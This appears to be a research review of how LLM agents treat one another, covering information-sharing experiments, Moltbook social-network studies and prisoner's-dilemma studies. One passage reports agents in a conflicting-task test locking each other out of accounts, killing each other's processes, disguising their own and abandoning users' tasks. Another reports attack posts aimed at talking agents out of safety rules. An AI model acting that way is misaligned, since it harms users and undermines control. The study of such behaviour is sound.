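The bonus nearly tripled o3's output. The researchers take this as evidence that o3 was able to help but indifferent, since a small payment should be enough to sway such an agent. But a merely indifferent agent would send everything once sending paid, and o3's response rate rose only from 60.1 to 68.6 per cent. Submissions rose more, from 44.6 to 77.4 per cent of ready tasks, although the bonus paid nothing for those. The bonus may have worked partly because agents inferred from it that somebody wanted them to share. Telling agents that sharing is valued, without paying for it, would separate this effect from that of the payment. Because the bonus means sharing is no longer payoff-neutral, the result shows how to get o3 to share more but doesn't explain why it held back.

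According to the researchers, protocols help models that lack competence and bonuses help models that are unwilling. The results for o3 fit that account, but GPT-5-mini and o3-mini, which they also classed as unwilling, both gained more from the protocol than from bonuses. The protocol doesn't test only competence, because one of its three lines instructs agents to send what others request. A model could have read the original instruction to cooperate as allowing trades, and the protocol rules out that reading.

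The restricted view was meant to test rivalry. In the ordinary game, every agent sees a board that lists each agent's revenue, with its own entry marked "(YOU)". An agent that reads the board as a ranking has a reason to let others fall behind, which would make *λ* negative. Without the board, GPT-5-mini's output rose by about half, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 15 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. But the restricted view also removed the public system messages and the agent's record of its own thoughts. GPT-5-mini may have produced more because it no longer saw the ranking, or because it no longer reread its own thoughts about trade.

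### Tests of newer models

All eight models date from 2025, and no one appears to have rerun the tests with later ones. The closest substitute is Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), which covers several newer Claude models but measures different things.

In one of its tests, four agents discuss a choice between two options, such as two investments, and then vote. The facts they all know favour the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favour the right one. All four want the same outcome, and none of them loses anything by speaking up. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time over 400 discussions. Groups running on the other models were right 17 to 36 per cent of the time, worse than guessing at random. A single agent given all the facts was right almost every time.

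These groups' failure to pool what they knew doesn't show that any agent was unwilling to share. An agent may never have mentioned its fact, or may have mentioned it and then given way to the majority. It also had no way of being sure that the fact was decisive. An agent that stayed silent was neutral under the definition used here, because nobody asked for the fact and the agent didn't knowingly withhold it. Sharing might not have been enough anyway, since *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) points out that an agent that receives everything another has observed may still fail to answer correctly.

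Anthropic also had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game in a shared code repository. Agents running on two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files, but much of their code conflicted and never made it into the game. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their code accepted, largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and had a high rate of accepted code. Staying out of another agent's files is neutral and often considerate, while rewriting them could be help or interference. The measure of code sharing doesn't distinguish help from interference.

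Models behaved far worse when helping others meant failing at their own task. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same program and asked each to convert it into a different programming language, without mentioning the other copies. Each copy could finish only by undoing the others' work. All the models tested soon assumed that the others were impeding them on purpose. They locked one another out of accounts, shut down one another's processes and disguised their own.

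How these conflicts ended depended on the model. In 98 per cent of 120 runs, copies of Mythos 5 eventually agreed a truce, sometimes after one had already locked the others out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't end at all. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare the speed of their versions, and the losers gave up their tasks, so two of the three users didn't get what they asked for. Because a truce like this requires agents to give up their tasks, it provides little evidence about how models behave when helping is free. It does show that a model's readiness to obstruct can depend heavily on whether its own task is at risk.

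### Help without an instruction to help

Yadav and colleagues did not test the models without the instruction to cooperate. If the prompt only described the tasks and the available actions, Gemini 2.5 Pro might share just as freely, or not at all. With that prompt, o3 might share even less if it had treated the game as a negotiation in spite of the instruction, or more if the talk of maximising revenue had led it to negotiate.

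The evidence on uninstructed help comes from settings too different to fill that gap. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) found that agents with separate tasks and no shared reward often helped one another and rarely refused. So models probably don't need a prompt telling them to cooperate before they help other agents.

An agent can also benefit another without meaning to. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents which knew nothing of one another used results that others had left behind. How often this happened varied between models, and for one of them it depended almost entirely on an ordinary instruction to check its work area again.

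The agents that left those results had no evident person or program to help, and probably saved them for their own later use. Other agents did benefit, but probably only as a side effect. Counting that benefit as cooperation would make a model seem more helpful just because it takes more notes. Abrahamsson and colleagues likewise treat their measure as a sign that information passed from one agent to another, and leave open whether any agent intended to share it.

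## How agents treat one another on an open network

In a laboratory conversation without a task, a program passes each message to the other agent and prompts it to reply. Agents can leave messages unanswered on Moltbook, a network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026 and works much like the discussion site Reddit. They post in topic communities ("submolts"), comment on one another's posts and vote on them, while people are only supposed to watch. Moltbook should therefore show how often agents choose not to reply, provided that their silence is a choice.

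### How an agent joins and takes part

Agents usually reach Moltbook through OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent joins. The agent installs a "skill", a text file of instructions from Moltbook, and registers with a single message to the server. The owner then confirms the account by email and with a post on X. Following instructions in the skill file, the agent adds Moltbook to its "heartbeat", a list of recurring tasks that OpenClaw runs every 30 minutes by default. From then on, the agent repeatedly downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

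Nobody pays agents to take part in Moltbook. Agents instead get instructions to "be the friend who shows up". Upvotes add up to a public score called karma, but karma had almost no correlation with how active an agent was (0.05). Some owners had a financial motive, though. In the largest submolt, 64.1 per cent of posts were automated operations for minting (creating) crypto tokens.

Four days after Moltbook launched, reporters revealed that a misconfigured database let anyone impersonate any agent, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*. Moltbook went offline, fixed the fault and reset every agent's access key. On 10 March, Meta confirmed that it had bought the network, which by then claimed about 2.8 million registered agents and 2 million posts. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised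 in October) counts over 4 million posts but only about 185,000 active agents. Agents therefore seem to have kept posting after the sale, although most registered accounts were never active. The more detailed studies cover only the network's first six weeks.

### Who replies to whom

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments made between 27 January and 9 March. Of the 519,297 posts that drew at least one comment, only 44,653 (8.6 per cent) had a comment from their own author. They report this as 91.4 per cent of authors never returning to their own threads, though the figure is a share of threads. Earlier research they cite found that authors on Reddit take part in roughly 30 to 40 per cent of their own threads.

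The real gap may be somewhat smaller, because authors often answer comments in nested replies, and Moltbook's API left out some of these. The researchers collected full threads for only 7,243 heavily discussed posts.

They also measured reciprocity, which is how often attention goes both ways. If agent A has responded to agent B, that counts as one link, and a response from B to A counts as another. With *E* links and *M* pairs of agents linked in both directions, reciprocity is

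*r* = 2*M* / *E* = 2 × 18,855 / 1,151,825 ≈ 3.3 per cent.

For comparison, Zerhoudi and colleagues cite 30 to 60 per cent for human online communities and 22 per cent for Twitter. The Twitter figure counts people who follow each other, so it isn't directly comparable with replies.

Three other studies measured reciprocity over different periods. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covered the first three and a half days, *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covered nine days, and *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked about 148,000 agents over the first month.

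| Study | Data end | Agents | Reciprocity | Posts with at least one comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 31 January | 6,159 | 19.7% | 94.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 February | 27,269 | 4.1% | Not given |
| Feng and colleagues | 28 February | 148,335 | 2.9% | 34.4% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 9 March | About 120,000 | 3.3% | 40.4% |

The studies may count pairs differently, but that can't explain the whole fall in the share of mutual links, from about 20 per cent to 3 or 4 per cent. The network's growth explains some of it, because an agent that reads a few posts from a feed of thousands rarely sees the same account twice. If 120,000 agents had chosen whom to answer at random, only about 0.008 per cent of links would have been mutual. Agents answered each other much more often than that, though a handful of very active accounts could account for much of the difference.

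Zerhoudi and colleagues used a language model trained on human debates and social media conversations to check whether comments engaged with posts. The model sorted pairs of messages by whether the second supported, disputed or rephrased the first, or had no argumentative link to it. Support appeared in 34.2 per cent of pairs, rephrasing in 1.3 per cent and conflict in 0.01 per cent, while 64.6 per cent had no link. The researchers give no human figures for comparison and say only that disagreement is frequent on human platforms.

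A comment can help without making an argument. If one agent asks how to stop a script from crashing and another replies with a working command, the reply neither supports nor disputes anything, so the classifier might well detect no link. The 64.6 per cent figure is therefore a poor measure of how many comments were useless to the agent that received them.

### Hostility and complaints

Feng and colleagues describe a network with more friction. They report that agents object when others break community norms, that early hostility makes later hostility in the same thread more likely, and that agents tend to disengage instead of escalating.

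A small GPT model marked every post and comment that insulted or attacked someone. Under hostile posts, 13.7 per cent of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6 per cent under other posts. After a hostile early comment, 25.9 per cent of later comments were hostile, compared with 11.1 per cent after a calm one.

The two teams define "conflict" differently, so those rates may be compatible with a conflict rate of 0.01 per cent. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted a message as conflict if it disputed another message. Feng and colleagues told their model to ignore mere disagreement and count only hostility. "Your test is wrong because it leaves out cached files" would count as conflict only in the first study, and a bare insult probably only in the second. Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled toxicity separately and classed 3.1 per cent of items as harassment, insults or similar abuse, which is close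 to MoltNet's rate under calm posts.

The conflict rate of 0.01 per cent seems too low, even as a measure of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues classed about 4 per cent of all content as attacks, such as attempts to talk agents out of their safety rules, and found that 7.5 per cent of responses to attack posts were warnings or reports. If attack posts drew an average number of comments, these responses would make up about 0.3 per cent of all comments (0.04 × 0.075), or 30 times the conflict rate. Not every warning or report disputes the post it answers, but the classifier probably missed some disagreement. Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well the classifier handles text written by agents.

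The pattern of hostility within threads also has more than one possible explanation. Agents may pick up hostility from what they read, but some topics attract insults however the thread begins. Zerhoudi and colleagues classed 35.6 per cent of political items as toxic, compared with 0.5 per cent of technical ones. One abusive account could also write several comments in the same thread. Showing that hostility spreads would require comparing threads on the same topic and excluding repeat comments from the same account.

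The two studies' findings conflict more directly on norms. Zerhoudi and colleagues report no evidence that agents enforce them, citing the 1,084 downvotes among 6.7 million comments. Feng and colleagues looked at posts about mbc-20, a token-trading scheme that flooded Moltbook with machine-readable code. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 of these posts, 96 per cent of that day's total. In submolts unrelated to crypto, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed the scheme in ordinary language, of which 305 were complaints. One complaint was that there were "zero actual conversations" left among the spam.

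Agents do object at least occasionally, and a study that counts only votes will miss these objections. But there were only 305 complaints, compared with roughly 600,000 minting posts, and Feng and colleagues don't report that any minting account stopped. If the complaints changed nothing, they were neutral towards the spammers, even though the word "enforcement" suggests otherwise.

Warnings are better evidence of cooperation. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) reports that risky instructions were more likely than other content to draw replies that upheld a norm. A warning under a dangerous instruction can protect the next reader and takes almost no effort to write. But in Zhang and colleagues' data, agents treated attack posts as material for philosophical discussion in 17 per cent of responses, more than twice as often as they warned others or reported the posts. They went along with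 the posts in 4.9 per cent of responses.

Some accounts were obstructive. Zerhoudi and colleagues classed 7.2 per cent of items as malicious, a category that includes scams and leaks of private data. Ten of the 30,528 accounts they analysed produced a fifth of all items labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious. The most prolific of the ten posted near-identical text repeatedly. Because so few accounts produced so much of this material, the totals are a poor guide to how agents in general treat one another.

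### Silence as a form of neutrality

Feng and colleagues call the typical reaction to hostility "cold-shouldering", because most hostile comments got no reply and most replies to the rest were neutral. But Holtz found that 93.5 per cent of all comments went unanswered. Silence is a reaction to hostility only if hostile comments go unanswered more often than friendly ones, and Feng and colleagues don't compare the two rates.

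Disengagement of this kind is neutral, whatever its cause. An agent that ignores an insult, or a "great post" comment on something it wrote, neither helps nor hinders the commenter's aims. Knowingly ignoring a request that nobody else can meet would be obstructive, but the large Moltbook studies count comments rather than requests, so they can't distinguish neutral silence from obstruction.

In many cases the agent may never have seen the comment, because until about 1 March Moltbook's checklist had no step for reading replies to one's own posts. An agent that never loaded those replies had no chance to help, so its silence isn't evidence of how willing it was.

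*Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) supports this explanation. It compares Moltbook with matched Reddit communities and finds that Moltbook authors came back after a challenge in only 1.2 per cent of cases. When they did, they often made a substantive correction. A controlled test of the agents' abilities also suggested that they were limited at least partly by how Moltbook runs them. The few authors who returned may have been unusually capable or closely supervised, so their corrections alone don't show that the rest would have done as well.

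Owners can also tell an agent to stay silent. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes SENTINEL, a cautious rule file for Moltbook that instructs the agent to "default to not engaging" when unsure and to disengage if another agent challenges it. An observer who sees only a quiet agent's behavior can't tell whether it is following such a file or its model tends not to engage with others.

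### Scripts, owners and unknown models

Some accounts probably had no language model choosing their actions. Zerhoudi and colleagues timed the 100 most active accounts that were still running at the end of their study. More than a quarter of the gaps between actions were under a second, and the busiest account had a median gap of 0.012 seconds, far too short for a model to read a post and write a reply. Holtz found that 34.1 per cent of messages were exact copies of others. Accounts like these weigh heavily in any average based on messages, so a typical agent could behave quite differently.

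People directed other accounts. TechRadar cites CNBC reporting that posts appeared to follow explicit human instructions. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, although agents can run at any hour. They also found signs of coordination in 13.7 per cent of agents, including 136 account names that posted the same minting text 2,411 times. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that there were no bot farms because almost every linked X account controlled a single agent. This is weak evidence, since one person can open many X accounts.

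The models behind most agents are unknown. Only 1.5 per cent of agents named one in their profile, and 89 per cent of those named Claude. Data from Moltbook therefore can't show whether, for example, GPT agents ignore others more than Claude agents do.

Sources also disagree about the agents' memory. Zerhoudi and colleagues say that agents on Moltbook keep no lasting memory between sessions, while Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, say that they have their own memory. Both could be true of different accounts, because owners run the agents on their own machines. An agent that can't remember its earlier exchanges can't return a favour or hold a grudge, even if its model would otherwise do so.

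Li and colleagues tested whether agents learn from how others respond. They took each agent's posts in successive batches of ten and found the average meaning of the best-scoring 30 per cent and of the worst-scoring 30 per cent. They then calculated

*NP* = Δ(worst) − Δ(best),

where each Δ is how much further the next batch lies from that group of posts than the current batch does. An agent that learns from votes moves away from its failures and towards its successes, which makes *NP* positive. The values centred on zero and looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random.

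Commenting on a post did not visibly affect an agent's later posts either. Its next 20 posts were no closer in meaning to the one it had commented on than its previous 20 had been. Models in laboratory debates did move towards their partners, but each model had its partner's latest words in its input. On Moltbook, the other agent's post has probably left the input by the time the agent writes something new.

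Feng and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about votes. They compared posts before and after each agent's most upvoted one, and 71 per cent of 9,214 agents strayed further from their stated interests afterwards. But their daily figures show agents drifting from those interests over the first week anyway, so they would find some drift wherever they split the record. Li and colleagues' shuffled votes are a better control, and their result also suggests that karma hardly works as a reward, at least for what agents write about.

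### What changed when the instructions changed

Zerhoudi and colleagues looked for causes by treating changes to Moltbook's instruction files as natural experiments. They compared 41 archived copies, identified six changes, and measured behaviour for seven days before and after each change, though the last had only four days of data afterwards.

| Date | Change | Before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit on comments | No visible effect |
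| 5 February | Check-ins every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts with a comment: 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first day | First-day actions per agent: 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | Ban on crypto promotion in the largest submolt | Crypto posts there per day: 24,055 to 4,167 |
| 25 February | Puzzle before a post appears; looser rules on following others | Posts per day: 12,176 to 31,629 |
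| About 1 March | New checklist, with replies to comments as top priority | Posts per day: 33,868 to 17,616; threads in which the author commented: 13.1% to 12.7% |

They conclude that hard constraints work, while agents ignore mild suggestions until these become a step in the checklist. Moltbook's instructions had long recommended upvoting helpful posts and welcoming newcomers, but agents rarely upvoted anything. The before-and-after figures support this conclusion less well than they seem to.

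The February comparisons overlap with a surge of minting posts. New agents made about as many posts on their first day after the limits of 8 February as before (3.6 against 3.8), but their comments fell from about 29 per agent to 0.4, even though the limit allowed 20. Many of these newcomers were probably minting accounts that never commented, since the largest burst of minting came on 9 February. These posts would have lowered the share of posts with a comment after 5 February even if agents were as ready to comment as before.

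The crypto ban has a similar problem. Crypto posts in the largest submolt fell by 83 per cent, but their share of posts there fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent. These figures imply that other posts, which the ban didn't cover, fell by 79 per cent, from about 35,300 a day to 7,500, so most of the decline in crypto posts must have had another cause.

The March checklist is the most useful test for social stance because it included instructions for agents to attend to one another. Its first priority was replying to activity on an agent's own posts, yet agents took part in their own threads no more often than before. It also had a new instruction to upvote whatever the agent enjoyed, but the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent. The number of posts, however, halved under an instruction not to post merely because time had passed. All three instructions were guidance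 rather than limits that the software enforced, so the distinction between hard and soft rules doesn't explain the results well.

Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that the reply instruction needed more time to take effect, but an agent that downloads the checklist every 30 minutes should start following a new version within hours. Many accounts may have been scripts that never read the checklist. The before-and-after comparison is also imprecise because it splits the data at 5 March, when an archive first captured the new version, so some days under the new checklist may count as "before". Accounts that started threads just before data collection ended also had little time to return to them.

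The amount of posting, the level of crypto spam and how much newcomers commented all changed during these weeks. Authors remained absent from their own threads, profiles stayed nearly identical, and the tone stayed agreeable. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute these persistent traits to the underlying models, but they also attribute the authors' absence to the missing checklist step. None of the six changes targeted tone or profiles, so the persistence of those two traits can't show whether the model or an unchanged instruction caused them. A change did target authors' absence, but the evidence on that trait covers only four days.

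The set-up therefore explains most of the silence on Moltbook better than a preference among the models for staying uninvolved does. The early checklist didn't send agents back to their threads, the feed grew faster than they could comment on it, and many accounts were not making choices. How much of the silence would remain without these obstacles is unknown. A researcher could find out by running agents on known models, telling a random half of them to return to their threads and reply, and logging which comments each agent loaded. If an agent had a direct question in its input and still didn't answer it, that would be much better evidence of a neutral default than any of the figures above.

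## What changes when points are at stake

Games with points avoid several problems that make Moltbook hard to interpret. Researchers know which model is playing, every agent has to choose, and the payoffs define which choice helps the other player. Much of the evidence for calling language models cooperative by default comes from such games. But a model may cooperate in them to raise the other player's score, or only to raise its own. The points are also hypothetical, since a model can't spend them.

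### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows the version in *CoopEval*, with A's points first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A scores one point more by defecting. The same is true for B, so two players who maximise their own scores get 1 point each, when they could have had 2 each by both cooperating.

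If A cooperates, A loses 1 point and B gains 2. Suppose A gives B's points a weight of *λ* relative to its own, as in the analysis of free help. Cooperating then changes the value of the outcome for A by 2*λ* − 1, so A should cooperate only if *λ* is above ½. When A loses nothing by helping, any *λ* above zero is enough. An agent with a *λ* of 0.3 would send a colleague a file if it lost nothing by doing so, but would defect in this game, although its attitude to the other party is the same in both cases.

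Repeating the game makes the choice harder to interpret, because even an agent with a *λ* of zero may now cooperate. Suppose B cooperates until A defects, then never cooperates again, and each round is followed by another with probability *δ*. A can expect 2 / (1 − *δ*) points from cooperating throughout and 3 + *δ* / (1 − *δ*) from defecting throughout. Cooperating therefore gives A at least as many expected points when *δ* is ½ or higher.

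### Single games and ways to restore cooperation

*CoopEval*, from April 2026, covers four games of this kind, including the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, each of three players can give up a point, which becomes half a point for everyone, including the giver. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, both receive the lower one, but the player who named it gets $2 more and the other gets $2 less, so each gains by undercutting the other until both reach $2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest while the other decides whether to share the returns. The first gains by investing only if the second shares, and the second earns more by not sharing, so a refusal to invest may reflect only distrust.

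The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. When the models played each game only once, all except GPT-4o consistently defected, in most cases every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. Its cooperation may not have been goodwill, since it sometimes recognised that one option was better for it and still randomised its choice to "stay unpredictable".

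Every prompt told the model to maximise its own points, so a model that defected was following its instructions. The results show that recent models can work out what benefits them and will act on it when asked. The results are much weaker evidence of what the same models would do without that instruction.

The researchers then added mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. In the table, 0 per cent is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 per cent is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulated population in which higher-scoring models become more common.

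| Mechanism | What it adds | Average payoff | Payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | The same partner, with an 80% chance of another round | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation | A new partner each round, with its recent moves on view | 32% | Not available |
| Extended reputation | The moves of the partner's earlier partners as well | 23% | Not available |
| Mediation | A third party that plays for anyone who delegates to it, by a published plan | 70% | 100% |
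| Contracts | Payments between players that depend on their moves | 80% | 100% |

A simple contract shows why payments work so well. If a defector must give a cooperator 2 points, a player who cooperates gets 2 points whatever the other does, while a player who defects gets only 1. Like the sharing bonus in the free-help experiment, the contract gets players to cooperate by rewarding them for it. Under all the mechanisms, the models mostly cited their own gain and strategic reasoning to justify their choices.

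Reputation worked worst, partly because the models had to track more information. They also responded to reputation backwards, cooperating less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record.

### The same dilemma in neutral words

Models can defect without being told to maximise points. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (January 2026), Pal, Mallela and colleagues gave models a prisoner's dilemma without the usual vocabulary. They called the other player "another agent" and the two options L and R. Each player got 3 points if both chose L (cooperation) and 1 if both chose R. If they chose differently, the one who chose R got 5 and the other got nothing. The researchers told the model that the final reward was the total number of points, but didn't tell it to maximise that total.

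The researchers gave each model each situation 50 times. The table shows how often the model cooperated. For the last column, they changed the payoffs so that the model lost no points by cooperating.

| Model | Single game | First of several rounds | First of several rounds, with "Maximize your own number of points" | After the model cooperated and the partner withheld, when cooperating was free |
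|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 41 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 always cooperated in the first round of a repeated game but never in a single-round game with the same payoffs. The prospect of later rounds can explain that difference, but a fixed concern for the partner can't. All five models would have looked cooperative in a study that included only the repeated game.

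The third column suggests that the instruction in *CoopEval* also matters, since a sentence with essentially the same meaning ended first-round cooperation in three of the five models. Other single sentences had equally large effects. For example, "Be a saint" made all five models always cooperate in the first round.

Two features of the design make the counts weaker evidence than they seem. The payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 come from Robert Axelrod's well-known computer tournaments, so a model might recognise the game from the numbers alone. Most of the models also ran at settings that make them nearly deterministic, so 50 identical answers are little more informative than one.

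Pal and colleagues also had the models play one another, with one game per pairing. When the prompt said that the game would last exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in the tenth round of every game, and the other four models cooperated throughout. Claude and GPT-4o cooperated in the tenth round even though no later round could reward them for it, and both had always defected in single-round games. The most likely reason for the change is that their input now included a record of nine cooperative rounds. They may have been reciprocating their partner's cooperation or just continuing a pattern, and we can't tell which from this game.

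### A game in which cooperating is free

The last column of the table comes closest to payoff-neutral help. In this series, cooperating gave the partner 10 points and took *x* points from the player, and Pal and colleagues varied *x* from 0 to 10. When *x* is 0, a player's points depend entirely on what the partner does. All five models cooperated every time in the first round. But four of the five almost always withheld after a round in which they had cooperated and their partner had withheld. After a round in which both had withheld, all five cooperated every time.

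Withholding after a partner's refusal gained the four models nothing in that round, though in a repeated game it might push the partner to cooperate later. But GPT-4o and Gemini also kept withholding after they had withheld and the partner had cooperated, GPT-4o every time and Gemini 46 times out of 50. Trying to change the partner's behavior can't explain this, because the partner had done nothing to punish.

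GPT-4o's choices here all fit a simple rule of repeating a move that has just scored well and otherwise switching. After withholding and receiving 10 points, it withheld again, as if its own move had earned them. This obstructed its partner, but GPT-4o was probably applying a rule of thumb that suits other games rather than trying to make the partner lose.

The researchers also supplied these histories. All five models opened by cooperating and kept cooperating after mutual cooperation, so two of them playing together would not have reached the situations in which they withheld cooperation. The result is evidence of how models respond to an unhelpful partner, and much weaker evidence that they would start out unhelpful.

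### Payoff size and language

Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves a game unchanged, much as a price is the same in dollars and in cents. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also play the same way when payoffs are scaled. Five models each played copies of themselves in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas about a criminal interrogation, for 10,000 games in all. The payoffs were penalties, and the researchers multiplied them by one of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. The prompts were in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese or Arabic.

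Every model's cooperation changed with the scale. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27 per cent of its decisions at one scale and 91 per cent at another, while Claude Haiku 4.5 varied only between 37 and 45 per cent. Models often moved in opposite directions, so an average across them hid much of the change.

The swing also varied with the language of the prompt, by a factor of about two within each model. Language itself may not be the cause, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the model to maximise a reward.

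None of these rates shows a model's default behavior, since every prompt included either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Qwen and Grok cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative at every scale, and all five models did so at the two smallest scales. Han and colleagues suggest differences in post-training as one possible reason for Qwen and Grok's results.

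The reversal could also occur because models misread the penalties as rewards. The unscaled penalties were 0, 2, 6 and 10. A model that mistakes them for rewards still faces a prisoner's dilemma, but with the two options swapped, so when it tries to be selfish it picks the option that the researchers score as cooperation. Han and colleagues confirmed that their software scored the moves correctly, but they note that this doesn't show that the models understood the dilemma. If some models did misread it, part of their measured cooperation came from failed attempts to be selfish. Asking each model which option leaves the other player better off would help to show whether it misread the penalties.

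### Talk between players

*Shall We Team Up* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), an early study of talk between competing agents, called cooperation "spontaneous" only if it did not come from instructions or from values instilled by training. Agents had to discover during the interaction that cooperating was to their advantage. This definition excludes the trained readiness to help that researchers would look for when nothing is at stake.

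In one of three scenarios that Wu and colleagues ran, 24 copies of GPT-4 each chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average won a dollar. When the agents had more rounds of discussion before choosing, their numbers were more alike and they wrote more often of a common strategy. Wu and colleagues took this as cooperation, because tied winners each received a full dollar.

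That rule makes the game much less competitive than it sounds. If all 24 agents choose 30, they all win. An agent that switches to 20 wins alone but still gets only one dollar, so it loses nothing by keeping to the agreement as long as the others do too. Agents may also have converged because they had read one another's suggestions.

Later models have faced harder tests, in which breaking an agreement can earn more points. Most of them defected in single games, but they cooperated much more when repetition or a contract made cooperation worthwhile. This doesn't contradict the 2024 result, which also concerned cooperation for advantage. Neither result shows that models help when they gain nothing from it.

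In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (September 2026), Lorè, Zhu and Heydari examined how non-binding messages affect play. Pairs drawn from four small open models played ten-round games, and in half of the games each agent sent its partner one sentence before every move. The messages cut the rate at which agents switched options between rounds from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent. With messages, agents also chose the cooperative option 18 to 23 percentage points more often, depending on the game, and scored more points.

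Without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B changed its move after every round in 91.5 per cent of its runs. It did so even in Harmony, a game in which cooperating always earns more for both the player and its partner. Both Qwen agents alternated from start to finish in 591 of 600 Harmony games. Each agent was setting back both itself and its partner every other round, which looks more like a failure to choose well than a stance. The cooperation rate alone would suggest a mixed attitude to the partner, because an agent that alternates cooperates half the time.

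Part of the messages' effect had little to do with their meaning. When Lorè and colleagues replaced the partner's message with unrelated text, Qwen's expected switching still fell by 7.4 percentage points, compared with 12.9 with the real message. Messages made agents switch more in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and in all five the prompt described a social or team situation.

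### From games to free help

Two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took part in both the neutral-wording study and the free-help experiment of Yadav and colleagues. Both shared information readily in the free-help experiment, yet Claude cooperated in none of its 50 single dilemmas and Gemini in only eight. A small positive *λ* would produce both patterns. Obedience would too, because the free-help prompt told agents to cooperate and the dilemma prompt didn't. Either way, defection in a game is a poor guide to whether a model will help when it loses no points by helping.

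OpenAI's o3, which often withheld information in that experiment, may be the opposite case. If it correctly interpreted the rule that sharing would not lower its score, no positive *λ* fits its behavior, and we would expect it to defect whenever defecting earns more points. If it misinterpreted the rules, its withholding is much weaker evidence of how it would act when points are at stake.

Cooperation in a repeated game doesn't establish goodwill, because a selfish player can also have good reason to cooperate. A cooperation rate from one prompt isn't enough to rank models by helpfulness, because changing the units can move one model's rate from 27 to 91 per cent.

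Cooperation in a single game is more informative, because a model that understands the payoffs and still gives up points for a partner it will never meet again should also help when it can do so without losing any. Llama, for example, cooperated in all 50 single games, and when cooperating didn't lower its score, it did so even after the partner had withheld help. The games also give some reason to expect that many models will stop helping a partner that has just failed to return their help, even when helping wouldn't lower their score.

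Varying the payoffs, as Pal and colleagues did, could provide a more direct test. Cooperating takes *x* points from an agent and gives its partner 10, so in a single game the agent should cooperate only if *λ* is above *x*/10. Setting *x* to zero would show whether a model helps when it loses nothing, and raising *x* would show how much it will give up. Pal and colleagues varied *x* only in repeated games, where the prospect of later rounds also affects the choice. Gemini's first-round cooperation fell from 50 out of 50 when *x* was 0 to five when *x* was 9, while Claude's never fell, even when *x* was 10 and mutual cooperation earned no more than mutual defection. A single-game version would also need several payoff scales, because the *x* at which a model stops cooperating may shift with the units.

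## Whether the tendencies hold across model families and versions

Claude Sonnet 4 shared information readily when it lost nothing by sharing, but it never cooperated in a single-round dilemma. Whether a tendency like this is stable depends on whether a researcher varies the run, the prompt and setting, the model version or the model family.

### Four kinds of stability

A model is stable across runs if it behaves much the same way each time a researcher repeats a test. Checking this takes many independent runs. A researcher needs about 390 independent games from each of two models to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, that one cooperates 50 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. In the free-help experiment by Yadav and colleagues, the margin of error over five runs was 2.9 tasks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.3 for o3-mini, so some models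 are much steadier than others.

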